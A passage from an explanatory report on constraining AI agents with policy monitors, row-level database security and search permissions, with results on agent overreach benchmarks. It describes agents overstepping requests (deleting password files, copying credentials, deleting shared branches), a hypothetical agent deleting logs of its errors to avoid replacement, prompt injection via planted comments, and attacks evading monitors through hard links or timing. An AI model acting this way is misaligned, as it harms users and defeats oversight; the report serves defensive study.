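The information-flow policy refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. This is very safe, but most useful tasks involve reading something an outsider wrote. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the effect and where the arguments came from. It completes nearly twice as many tasks with about the same security, but its completion rate still drops 21 points when nobody is attacking. AgentCap lost only 3 points with the same model, though it let through 5.1% of attacks. A retailer whose agent can send money might accept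 FORGE's 21-point loss, but one whose agent only drafts reports probably wouldn't.

Enforcement can also help an agent do its job. Palumbo and colleagues translated customer service rules for an airline and a shop into Datalog and tested three models. With the rules enforced, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, because agents often corrected themselves when a refusal came with an explanation. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse at the airline tasks.

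The check itself took a median of 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side, with 32 agents running at once. Most of the extra run time comes from agents retrying after a refusal. On AgentDojo, the provenance policy raised the average run from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds. In a medical research system where agents had to get approval before consulting a drug database, they made 40 unauthorized lookups without FORGE and none with it. FORGE raised the average run there from 59 to 67 seconds.

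### Tether: finding out what a command really does

FORGE can analyze a tool called "send email" because the name and arguments show what it does. Many agents type commands into a terminal, where one command can run a script that reads, copies and uploads files. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built for these agents at Google DeepMind.

Their example has three steps. An agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that looks only at the command must allow both or refuse both. Tether handles each command as follows:

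1. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, and a local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. It records the program's system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open a file or connect to a network.
3. It translates them into a list of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". There are eleven of these.
4. It checks each action against the policy and updates the security labels. The copy in the example changes the report's label from "public" to "sensitive".
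5. If the policy allows everything, Tether applies the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The second upload fails because the report is now sensitive. The label would also follow the inventory through any number of intermediate files. Dogwood has no such labels, so its rules must spell out every chain of copies. With *m* ways to copy a file and chains of up to *k* steps, that takes

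*m* + *m*<sup>2</sup> + ... + *m*<sup>k</sup>

patterns. Three ways and four steps already need 120, and a chain of five steps evades them all. A broader Dogwood rule could block the upload of anything written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block unrelated public files.

AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes another approach, in which scripts have no direct access to the machine and Cedar authorizes each operation they request. This avoids having to guess what a command does, but people have to write their scripts in a special language.

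Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in which a language model reviews an agent's commands:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% of 344 | 4.7% of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

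Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, and it could reach different verdicts on the same run. But the 100% covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. It excludes runs with background programs or database queries, which Tether can block entirely but not follow in detail, and attacks that break no rule about where data goes, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent may edit. Catching some errors, such as deleting the wrong refund, takes a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need such a judgement.

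Tether can't detect which data a program used, so it treats everything the program read as possibly included in its output. This precaution causes some of the false alarms. For example, a search through all files counts as reading the secret ones, even if it finds nothing there. Tracing every system call also slowed the experiments, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing the tracing tool.

### Deriving a policy from logs

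Logged requests can help write the policy as well as check it afterwards. The retailer could record for 90 days which permissions its agent uses, then remove the rest. This is attractive when identities use only 1% of their permissions, as in the analysis of cloud services mentioned earlier.

Such a policy leaves out many rare but necessary actions. If an action is needed once a year on an unpredictable day, the chance that a 90-day log misses it is 1 − 90/365, or about 75%. Of twenty such actions, the retailer should expect the policy to omit about fifteen, including some needed in emergencies, when a refusal does the most harm. A longer log misses fewer of these actions but keeps more permissions that the agent no longer needs.

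Another weakness of agent logs is that they record what an agent habitually accesses, whether or not it needs that access. An agent that always downloads every region's refunds will appear to need them all.

Sistla and colleagues used recorded runs to refine Tether's policy. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tested them on benchmark runs, and the model revised them. After each round, the researchers checked that the policy still met a fixed set of safety requirements, so that fitting the rules to past behaviour couldn't remove a protection unnoticed. The final policy had 24 rules.

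Tether still blocked 74 harmless runs. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected system file, sometimes because installing a software package required it. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct, since the task hadn't asked for the edit, and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. The share of harmless runs it blocks could well be higher on unfamiliar tasks, because they refined its rules on runs from the same benchmarks. They also note that practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux, took around five years to develop.

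### What formal analysis of a policy can prove

Testing a policy covers the requests that somebody thought of. Formal analysis translates the policy into mathematics and covers every possible request. AWS describes several uses for Cedar:

- **Rules that never apply.** A rule that requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum can't allow anything. The author probably meant "or".
- **Rules that always apply.** A condition that an order contains at least 100 items or fewer than 100 is no condition at all.
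- **Rules that cancel each other.** If one rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100 and another forbids theirs below $500, the first has no effect.
- **Changes in what a policy allows.** One edit adds a condition to an exception and looks stricter. The analysis shows that it allows more, including an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old policy refused.

The last check is probably most useful for a retailer that changes its rules every month, because it can confirm that an edit grants no new access.

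This analysis isn't possible with Dogwood's conditions on past events, which is one reason AWS made it a separate language. The loss matters because such rules are easy to get wrong. AWS's example for a banking agent has separate permit rules for recent prices, a spending cap and human approval. One matching permit is enough in Cedar and Dogwood, so a trade doesn't have to satisfy all three rules. The approval rule permits any trade below $25,000, however old the price and however much the agent has already traded. Another rule is meant to withdraw trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. As published, it allows trading only after such a gap, because it has "unless" where it needs "when".

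Tether can analyse sequences of actions. Its policy language is part of Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy for sequences of any length. For example, data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network, and an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can never gain administrator rights. To prove a property, they show that if it holds before an allowed action, it also holds afterwards, so it holds after every step.

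These proofs assume that the list of abstract actions is correct. When Sistla and colleagues tested Tether with an adversarial agent, 40% of its attacks succeeded at first because the component that translates system calls had gaps. For example, it overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name. They fixed the gaps, and after three versions no attack succeeded. Similarly, a proof about the retailer's policy can show that no agent deletes a restricted refund, but not that the fraud team labelled the right refunds.

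### When the facts or the decision point fail

A correct rule can lead to a wrong decision if its facts are out of date. If the decision point stores the ticket's status to save time, the agent can keep deleting refunds after Dana closes the ticket, just as it can when a revocation is slow to arrive. The retailer could store facts that rarely change, such as Dana's region, and look up the ticket's status before each deletion.

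Even a fresh fact can change between the check and the action. The fraud team might mark a refund as restricted in the few milliseconds after the policy engine approves its deletion. To prevent this, the database can check, as part of the deletion, that the record is still the version the engine checked. FORGE has a related weakness, because when an action starts several tasks at once, the graph may not yet contain all their events when the next decision is due.

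The decision point can also become unreachable. NIST warns that an attack or an operating error at a hosting provider could cause this and stop an entire organisation from working, so it recommends running copies in several places. The retailer still has to decide what happens if every copy fails. Refusing every request is safe but stops the business, while allowing every request gives attackers a reason to cause the failure. The rule can differ by action, so the agent could keep reading store addresses under its last approved permissions, but it should not delete refunds or send email until the decision point is back.

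Someone who controls the decision point can do more damage than an outage. NIST notes that an administrator who can edit the rules may make mistakes or unapproved changes, and calls for every change to be logged. An agent that can edit its own policy poses the same risk, so the rules should never allow an agent to change them.

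## Row-level access in databases and data lakes

A policy can decide on each deletion separately because each call identifies one refund, but a single read can cover many refunds. To explain October's rise, Dana's agent might query the database for total refunds by store, which reads every row in the table. Refusing the query would stop the work, but running it would expose every region's figures. The retailer therefore needs to control which records in a table a principal can see, not only which tables. This is called row-level access.

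Row-level access control is most needed in a data lake, where a company keeps files from many of its systems in cheap cloud storage so that different programs can analyse them together. A table in a lake is often just a set of large files and a catalog entry describing their columns. One file may hold October's refunds for every region, including card numbers, and anyone with permission to open the file can read all of it.

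### Who should see which refunds

Suppose the refund table has six rows, and that Dana, a finance auditor and Dana's agent all have some access to it:

| Refund | Region | Classification | Customer | Card number | Amount | Who sees the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | North | internal | Ames | 5500 1182 | $120 | Dana, auditor, agent |
| 4418 | North | internal | Ames | 5500 1182 | $120 | Dana, auditor, agent |
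| 4502 | North | restricted | Brandt | 5500 7730 | $60 | Dana, auditor |
| 4610 | South | internal | Castro | 5500 2051 | $400 | Auditor |
| 4611 | South | internal | Dunn | 5500 9468 | $200 | Auditor |
| 4702 | West | internal | Ellis | 5500 3317 | $300 | Auditor |

The agent sees fewer rows than Dana because the retailer keeps refunds under fraud investigation away from agents, and the agent gets only what both it and Dana may see. The three also need different columns:

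| | Customer | Card number |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Full name | Last four digits |
| Finance auditor | Hidden | Full number |
| Dana's agent | A code that stays the same for each customer | Hidden |

The auditor doesn't need names to match refunds to card payments across the company. The agent needs the code to look for duplicates. If the retailer replaced every name with asterisks, two customers who each returned a $120 jacket would look like one customer, and the agent would probably delete more legitimate refunds than before.

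A rule can also hide a column in only some rows. AWS's *Data filtering and cell-level security in Lake Formation* describes a filter that shows street addresses for people in the US but hides them for people in the UK.

### How the database rewrites a query

Suppose the agent wants to know the company's average refund, and sends this query in SQL, the usual language for databases:

```
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM refunds;
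```

The database engine looks up the agent's row rule, adds it as a condition, and runs this instead:

```
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM refunds
WHERE region = 'North'
  AND classification <> 'restricted';
```

The engine adds the condition after the query arrives, so the agent doesn't need to account for the rule and can't remove the condition. A missing label is also safer here than in the Cedar policy, where it could allow a deletion. If a refund has no classification, SQL treats the comparison with "restricted" as unknown and leaves the row out.

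The retailer could instead instruct the language model to add the condition to every query it writes. But *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which evaluates how well models follow access rules, notes that it is hard to keep a model's free-form output within a role's permissions. A comment planted in a refund might cause the model to omit the condition, but it has no effect on the engine.

Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described how to control access by adding restrictions to a user's query. They designed the method for INGRES, a database they were building at Berkeley. In one of their examples, an employee called Smith may see only his own record, and asks for Jones's salary. The system adds his restriction and searches for an employee whose name is both Jones and Smith, so it finds nobody. The rewritten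 query can run without any further checks. Rasin, Herbick and colleagues, in *On Vulnerability of Access Control Restrictions to Timing Attacks*, describe row controls in Oracle, Db2 and PostgreSQL, and conclude that most still work by adding conditions to the query.

Rewriting can make the answer depend on how someone phrases the question. In another of Stonebraker and Wong's examples, Jones may see the names and salaries of employees who earn more than their managers. If he asks for these employees with a query that compares each employee's record with the manager's, the system applies the restriction to both records and returns only employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers. If he asks only for names and salaries, he gets everyone he is allowed to see. Stonebraker and Wong knew about this problem and thought a fix would be too complicated to be worthwhile. It matters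 more for an agent, which may phrase the same question differently from one day to the next and get different answers.

### A wrong total without an error

Averages and totals cause worse problems. In Stonebraker and Wong's sample table, six employees have an average salary of 18,500. If an employee who may see only the toy department asks for the company average, the rewritten query returns 12,500, the toy department's average. Stonebraker and Wong remark that this is "probably not what he wants".

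Dana's agent would have the same problem:

| Question | True answer | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Average refund in the whole company | $200 | $120 |
| Average refund in North | $100 | $120 |
| Total refunds in North | $300 | $240 |

North refunded $300, and its refunds are half the company's average size, but the agent would tell Dana that North refunded $240 and that its refunds are average. Every query succeeded, so nothing prompts the agent to add a caveat. A manager who uses the system daily might know that it shows her only North's data, but the agent sees only the query results.

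In 2004, Rizvi and colleagues gave names to the two ways of handling such a query. In the Truman model, after the film *The Truman Show*, the system silently changes the query. Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues, in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, write this as

*Q*<sub>s</sub>(*D*) = *Q*(*D*<sub>u</sub>),

where *Q* is the user's query, *D* is the whole database, *D*<sub>u</sub> is the part that the user may see, and *Q*<sub>s</sub> is the query that the system actually runs. In their example, a student called Alice asks for the highest grade in a course. The system returns her own highest grade, and she may conclude that she is the best in the class.

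In the Non-Truman model, the system runs valid queries unchanged and rejects all others. A query is valid if the user could get the same answer from permitted data alone. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) illustrates two forms of this test. A student's query for the average of her own grades is always valid. If students may also see average grades for courses with more than ten students, a query for the average in course 101 is valid only if that course has more than ten students.

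Rejection is usually better for an agent, which can read the refusal, ask about North alone, and tell Dana what its figures leave out. But a cautious system will refuse some harmless queries because, as Kanza and colleagues point out, no procedure can test validity for every possible query. A refusal can also reveal that restricted data exists. If the agent asks for North's total and the database refuses, the agent learns that North has refunds it may not see, and the fraud team may not want anyone to know that.

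Some tests of agents don't cover silent filtering, in which a query runs on only part of the data and can return a misleading average. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) assesses models that turn questions into SQL and defines only two correct outcomes, allow and deny, neither of which describes such a query.

The retailer could also filter the rows and attach a note to the result, such as "covers only refunds that agents may see in North". Snowflake, a cloud data company, does something similar for tools. Until September 2026, it rejected an agent's whole run if the user's role couldn't access one of the agent's tools. It now runs the agent with the remaining tools and returns a warning for each missing one. Snowflake doesn't add such a note to the result when it filters rows. Its *Understanding row access policies* warns that counts and maximums on a protected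 table cover only the rows that the user may see.

### When several engines read the same files

In an ordinary database, a single engine controls the files, so every query goes through the step that adds conditions. In a lake, the retailer might use one engine for reports, another for large calculations and a third for its agents. If it puts the row rule only in the reporting engine, an agent can read South's refunds through either of the other two.

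Companies therefore keep the rules in a central catalog that all the engines consult. AWS's *How Lake Formation application integration works* describes the procedure for Lake Formation, the catalog service for lakes on Amazon's cloud:

1. An administrator registers the storage location and the engine, and grants permissions to users.
2. A user sends a query to the engine.
3. The engine asks Lake Formation for the table's description and for credentials to read it.
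4. If the user may access the table, Lake Formation returns temporary storage credentials.
5. The engine reads the files, removes what the user may not see, and returns the rest.

Until they expire, the temporary credentials let the engine read data that the user isn't allowed to see. Lake Formation issues the credentials without handling the data, so the engine does the filtering. AWS says it trusts engines to filter properly and requires them to fail the query if they can't. A faulty or compromised engine could still return South's refunds.

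AWS's *Integrating third-party services with Lake Formation* also describes central enforcement, in which Lake Formation reads and filters the data itself and sends outside engines only the permitted part. The retailer should prefer this for any engine it can't vouch for.

Some programs, such as those that train models, read the underlying files directly instead of going through the tables. AWS now allows this under the catalog's permissions, but only if the principal may read every row and column of the table. The restriction is sensible because storage credentials apply to whole files and can't be used to hide individual rows. Dana's agent doesn't have full access, so it would have to use the table.

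### Tags, masks and three current systems

A company with thousands of tables can't write a rule for each. Instead, it can tag its data, for instance by labelling every column that contains card numbers, and write one rule for each tag. A column mask is a rule that changes a value before the user sees it. In Databricks, another data platform, a mask can show only the last four characters of a US social security number, and one policy can apply that mask to every column with the relevant tag.

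This makes the tags part of the security system. If a developer adds a column of card numbers and forgets the tag, the mask doesn't apply. Anyone who can remove a tag can unmask the data, so Databricks lets companies control who may assign its "governed tags". Databricks' *Requirements, quotas, and limitations for row filter and column mask policies* warns that tag changes may not take effect for a few minutes, and that replacing a view (a saved query that people use like a table) with a new version deletes its tags and any policies attached directly to it.

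The three vendors' documentation shows how differently they handle rows:

| | AWS Lake Formation | Databricks Unity Catalog | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What removes the rows | The query engine, or Lake Formation under central enforcement | Databricks' own engine | Snowflake's own engine, through a temporary view |
| What a row rule can contain | Comparisons between a column and a fixed value | A function that returns yes or no for each row | An expression that can look up another table |
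| What the rule leaves open | Everything except reading | Search indexes built from the table | Inserting rows, and changing or deleting visible ones |

Lake Formation has the simplest row-access rules. AWS's *PartiQL support in row filter expressions* excludes functions and comparisons between columns, so a retailer that restricts managers to their own regions needs twenty filters for twenty regions. In Snowflake, one policy can look up each manager's region in a separate table, and an administrator updates a row in that table when a manager moves. Snowflake warns that these lookups can slow queries.

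Databricks accepts only one row filter for a given user and table. If two different filters apply, it blocks access and returns an error. This is inconvenient, but administrators don't have to predict how two rules combine. As of February 2026, Databricks also didn't let outside programs read filtered tables through two of its standard interfaces, whereas AWS would give such programs access and rely on them to apply the filters.

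The last row of the comparison matters for Dana's clean-up. Lake Formation's filters and Snowflake's row policies can limit what the agent reads, but they don't stop an agent with delete permission from deleting the rows it can see. Oracle's version can also restrict deletions. In Byun's example, one policy covers reading, inserting, updating and deleting, so the database would add the region condition to a deletion too. That would protect South's refunds, but not the second jacket refund in North.

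Copying data can also bypass row policies. When someone in Snowflake creates a table from a query on a protected table, the new table contains only the rows that person could see, but it has no row policy of its own. An agent that saves North's refunds to a working table could therefore expose them to anyone who can read that table.

### Service accounts that the row rules skip

The commonest way for an agent to escape row rules is to use an account that they don't cover. Some programs do need every row. The nightly refund report totals all regions, and a Databricks policy can exempt it in two lines:

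```
TO `account users`
EXCEPT `refund_report`
```

Databricks warns that exempt accounts see unfiltered and unmasked data, and that only trusted accounts should be exempt. Suppose a developer connects Dana's agent to the database through the report's exempt account because that account already works. The engine then adds no condition to the agent's queries, whether the agent is looking up the average refund or following a planted comment to list South's customers. An administrator who tests the retailer's row rule from Dana's account won't see the problem, because the rule is correct, switched on and works for that account.

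According to Immuta's *How to Build a Governed RAG Agent in Snowflake*, most demonstrations of AI on company data run the agent under a single service role, so every user sees the same data. Immuta sells a fix for this problem, but its claim is consistent with the Cloud Security Alliance survey, which found that shared service accounts were common. Silent filtering can also tempt developers to use the exempt account, since they may find that it fixes the agent's wrong totals. With that account, the agent correctly reports the company's average refund as $200.

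A delegated token that names the user solves this, as it did for the clerk who asked for South's refunds. In Oracle's version, the database applies the row rules for that user to every query, so it returns only permitted rows even if an attacker gets the model to request an entire table.

In Snowflake's *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents*, the application sets an attribute such as "region" when it starts the agent, and the row policy compares each row with that attribute. Snowflake recommends making the attribute immutable, because an agent that can run its own commands might otherwise change "North" to "South".

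Using Dana's identity limits the agent to what Dana may see, which can still be too much. IDSA's *When your Snowflake AI agent can query everything you can query* notes that a user's role often has broad read access because nobody prioritised narrowing it. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a limit on access that applies only when an agent is active. Classmethod's *I tried masking PII only when using Snowflake CoCo with Snowflake's IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED* shows that Snowflake can also mask a column only for agents, so Dana could see customers' names while her agent sees asterisks.

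Developers who keep the exempt account sometimes filter in the application instead. The agent's software fetches all six refunds and discards those outside North. The final answer may look the same, but South's refunds have crossed the network and may remain in the software's memory and logs. If the model does the filtering, they also enter its context, where a planted instruction can cause the model to leak them. Every application also needs its own correct copy of the filter. When the database filters first, the agent never receives South's refunds and so cannot leak them.

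### Permissions in document search

Much of what an agent reads is text, such as emails, policies and customers' comments. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits documents into passages and stores a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents each passage's meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's vector and gives them to the model.

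*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes vector search without access controls as a search that "does not know who is asking". Vector databases arrived without the access controls that conventional databases had developed over forty years, and several early releases had no authentication. Storing only vectors wouldn't protect the documents, because researchers have reconstructed most of a text from its vector.

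The search system must check permissions before a passage reaches the model, because after that only the model's own behaviour keeps the passage out of the answer. A row rule on the original table may not help, because the search index is a copy. If the retailer uses Databricks to index the comments in its refund table, the index includes every row, and searches ignore the table's row filters and masks. Snowflake's *Cortex Search* runs searches with the rights of the index's owner. In Snowflake's example, the application filters results to one region, and if it omits that filter, nothing else in the example limits the results by region.

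Copies also go out of date. The index in Snowflake's example checks for changes about once a day. If the fraud team marks refund 4502 as restricted this morning, a search that relies on the label in the index might return its comment until tomorrow.

Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, can compare the user's identity with permissions stored alongside each document. Microsoft requires both the application and the user to have access. If the service can't check the permissions, it returns an error instead of partly filtered results, which could mislead the agent.

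Whether a system checks permissions before or after ranking passages affects quality as well as security. Suppose nine of the ten passages closest to Dana's question are from South, which Dana isn't allowed to read, and the next twenty are all from North. The agent gets only one passage if the system picks the top ten and then checks permissions, but it gets ten if the system removes South's passages before ranking.

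*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, reports an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri in which row-level security in the database engine cut leaks between customers' data from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. This result alone is weak evidence, because a system that leaks on 0.2% of queries has about a 14% chance of running 1,000 queries without a leak. The better argument for row-level security is that the engine applies its condition to every query. The survey also describes a filter that used AI to infer what each role should see. It scored 0.89 on F1, which penalises both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed passages, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

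*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends rechecking permissions just before retrieved text enters the model, but notes that access control does not reliably stop prompt injection through documents that anyone may read.

### Working out hidden values from permitted ones

Even a perfect row filter can't control what someone deduces from the rows and totals it allows. Suppose a company hides individual salaries but permits averages over at least three people. Stonebraker and Wong showed how to find one employee's salary anyway. In their sample table, this takes three permitted queries about employees in alphabetical order:

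| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many employees are there from Evans onward? | 4 |
| What is their average salary? | 19,750 |
| What is the average salary of those after Evans? | 21,666.67 |

The four employees earn 4 × 19,750 = 79,000 in total, and the three after Evans earn 3 × 21,666.67 = 65,000, so Evans earns 14,000. Raising the minimum to ten people wouldn't help in a larger company, because the same subtraction works with groups of eleven and ten. Stonebraker and Wong decided that preventing this inference would require complex monitoring of each user's queries over time, so they allowed unfiltered averages only over a whole table.

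An agent can make such a deduction without anyone planning an attack. Suppose Dana's agent totals North's refunds at $240 and then finds a company dashboard that shows $300. Because it was asked to explain refunds, it may well report an unexplained $60 difference. If Dana forwards the report to her store managers, they learn that something is missing from the table, and an employee involved in the fraud may recognise the amount.

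Two sources that are harmless separately can also be harmful when combined. In an example from Kanza and colleagues, one list shows students with their grades and another shows courses with the grades given in them. Neither list shows who took which course, but if the grade 78 appears only once in each, it links a student to a course.

Relationships within the data cause similar leaks. If a customer's city is hidden but the postcode is visible, users can work out the city from the postcode. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues) proposes also hiding some non-sensitive values, so that users can't infer anything about the sensitive ones. The method hides as few of these extra values as it can, but an agent that needs them will do worse work. It can also only account for relationships that somebody has identified.

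Errors can also reveal hidden rows. If the agent tries to create a refund numbered 4502 and a row it can't see already has that number, the resulting error reveals that the row exists. Snowflake removes information from some error messages that involve row policies, which makes leaks less likely but also makes it harder for an agent to understand what went wrong.

Finally, hidden rows take time to filter out. Rasin and colleagues tested this on PostgreSQL with 148,654 salary records from San Francisco and a user who could see only the health department. They chose salary ranges that always returned five rows to this user, while the number of hidden rows varied from 2 to 232. With a simple rule, the average query took between 16 and 22 milliseconds, and the differences mostly disappeared in the noise. They then added a one-millisecond delay to the rule, to imitate one that has to look things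 up in other tables. The average time now rose from 28 milliseconds with 2 hidden rows to 550 with 232. From these times they fitted the line

*y* = 2.27*x* + 24.81,

where *y* is the time in milliseconds and *x* is the number of hidden rows. For a new range that took 220 milliseconds, the line gives 86 hidden rows, and the true number was 79.

The conditions favoured the attacker, since the researchers restarted the database between runs to clear its memory, which an ordinary user can't do. An agent could still repeat such queries thousands of times. Rules that look up a manager's region in another table are easier to maintain, but they are also the most likely to leak this way. Rasin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for the query patterns such an attack produces.

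## How agents misread requests and do more than they were asked

Row filters limit what Dana's agent can learn, but the agent still has to decide what to do with the refunds it sees. It has permission to delete refunds in North because Dana asked for a clean-up, and the result depends on how it interprets her request.

### Four causes of an unwanted action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Applied to Dana's request, the four causes look like this:

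| Cause | What happens | Example from Dana's clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach | The agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve | It finds duplicates in September's refunds too, and deletes them |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what its action will affect | It deletes the second jacket refund, or works on the live table believing it to be a test copy |
| Prompt injection | Someone plants instructions in material the agent reads | It obeys a customer's comment that tells it to delete refund 4417 |
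| A goal of the model's own | The agent works towards something nobody asked for | It deletes log entries about its earlier errors so that the retailer won't replace it |

Anthropic's examples from real work show models doing more than they were asked or making honest mistakes. It reported that, at the time, it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

An honest mistake and overreach can look the same in a log. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the user would have wanted the action if everything the agent believed about the data were true. Dana would have wanted the second jacket refund deleted if it really had been a duplicate, so deleting it is an honest mistake. The September duplicates are real, but she didn't ask for their removal, so deleting them is overreach. The two also need different remedies. An order number next to each refund would show the agent that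 the customer bought two jackets, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the September duplicates.

A vague request can leave it unclear what the user wants done. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Dana's request is also unclear, because she may want duplicates deleted, merged or only marked, and she may mean October's or all of them.

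### What counts as overreach

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition. An action *a* is overeager if

*a* ∉ *Auth* and (*a* changes something, or *a* reads something in *Sens*).

*Auth* is the set of actions that the user's request authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. *Sens* is a list of sensitive places, such as password files, that somebody draws up in advance. Dana's agent is overeager if it opens card numbers that the task doesn't call for and that the retailer has listed as sensitive, but not if it looks at store addresses she didn't mention. Actions that the agent considers but never takes don't count.

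The definition doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Deleting the second jacket refund therefore meets the definition, because Dana authorized removing duplicates and this refund isn't one. Measurements based on the definition can mix honest mistakes with overreach in the narrower sense.

*Auth* is also different from the agent's permissions. The retailer's server lets the agent delete any record in North, but only deletions of real duplicates are in *Auth*. The server can compute the permissions from its records, but only Dana knows what she authorized, and she may not have thought about September until the agent asks.

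### A benchmark of harmless requests

Qu and colleagues tested coding agents on requests with no attacker and no trick in the wording. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the passwords, yet they would have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

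The benchmark has 500 such scenarios. Each contains traps, which are out-of-scope actions that fixed rules can detect in a record of the agent's commands, tool calls and file changes. A run counts as overeager if the agent takes at least one of these actions. The researchers accepted a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without taking any of them, and if a script imitating a cautious agent took fewer of them than a script imitating an overeager agent. They made about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models.

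They also tested whether agents behave better when the user spells out the limits. Claude Code received 76 requests in two versions, one with a paragraph on what the user consented to and one without it. Claude Code can run other companies' models, and the researchers tried three:

| Model inside Claude Code | Overeager runs with the scope stated | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
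| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The jump from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 runs) therefore comes from GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, and not from one of Anthropic's. Qu and colleagues chose these scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In the main benchmark, which also varied the style of the request, the files and the number of distractions, stating the scope made only a 2.6-point difference for GLM-4.6. An explicit limit probably helps, but how much depends heavily on the task.

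The choice of agent software made a larger difference. Three of the products carry on by default, while OpenHands tends to stop and ask before it continues:

| Agent software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
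| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The permissive products overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. OpenHands overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%, excluding runs that timed out. It also completed slightly more tasks, so asking did not seem to hinder its work.

These rates don't describe everyday use. The researchers switched off the permission prompts that let a user refuse a command, and they put a trap in every scenario, such as a folder with the only copy of a password, which most real folders don't contain. When a person re-examined 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged turned out to be acceptable. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario, but that type was among the most frequently flagged for most combinations, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

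### When a different test reverses the ranking

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes a test that looks for each agent's weak spots. They combined four agent products with five models and ran each of the 20 pairs 500 times. After every batch, their software estimated which kinds of scenario most often led that pair to overreach and ran more of those, while keeping a minimum number of runs for every kind. The software also added small pressures to the requests or files.

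Of the 10,000 runs, 19.51% were overeager. The rate ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5. In one scenario, the user asked only to migrate an old database, but all four agents shown also copied live database credentials into a file, where anyone who had it could read them.

OpenHands, the safest product in the earlier benchmark, was now the worst. The reversal is clearest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which appears in both:

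| Agent software running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | First benchmark | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

SNARE counts any unexpected addition or deletion of a file as overreach, even one the user would have accepted. An agent that leaves working notes in the folder could therefore score badly without doing any harm. Some of OpenHands' increase may come from this rule and some from the search for weak spots, but the published totals don't separate the two. Neither ranking is a sound basis for a retailer to choose an agent.

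Both tests show that the software around the model matters. In SNARE, it accounts for 56% of the explained variation between pairs, the model for 21%, and combinations of the two for the remaining 23%. Weaknesses also tend to differ between pairs. Only 26 of the 1,000 scenarios triggered overreach in at least 80% of the pairs that ran them, so the retailer would learn more by testing its own combination than by reading about another. Qu and colleagues stress that SNARE measures how often a determined tester can elicit overreach, not how often it happens in normal work.

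### Audits that continue real work

Another weakness of artificial scenarios is that capable models increasingly detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, instead started from 100 recordings of real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, and cut each one off partway. An auditor model then continued the session by playing the user and supplying the results of tool calls, while the model under test played the agent.

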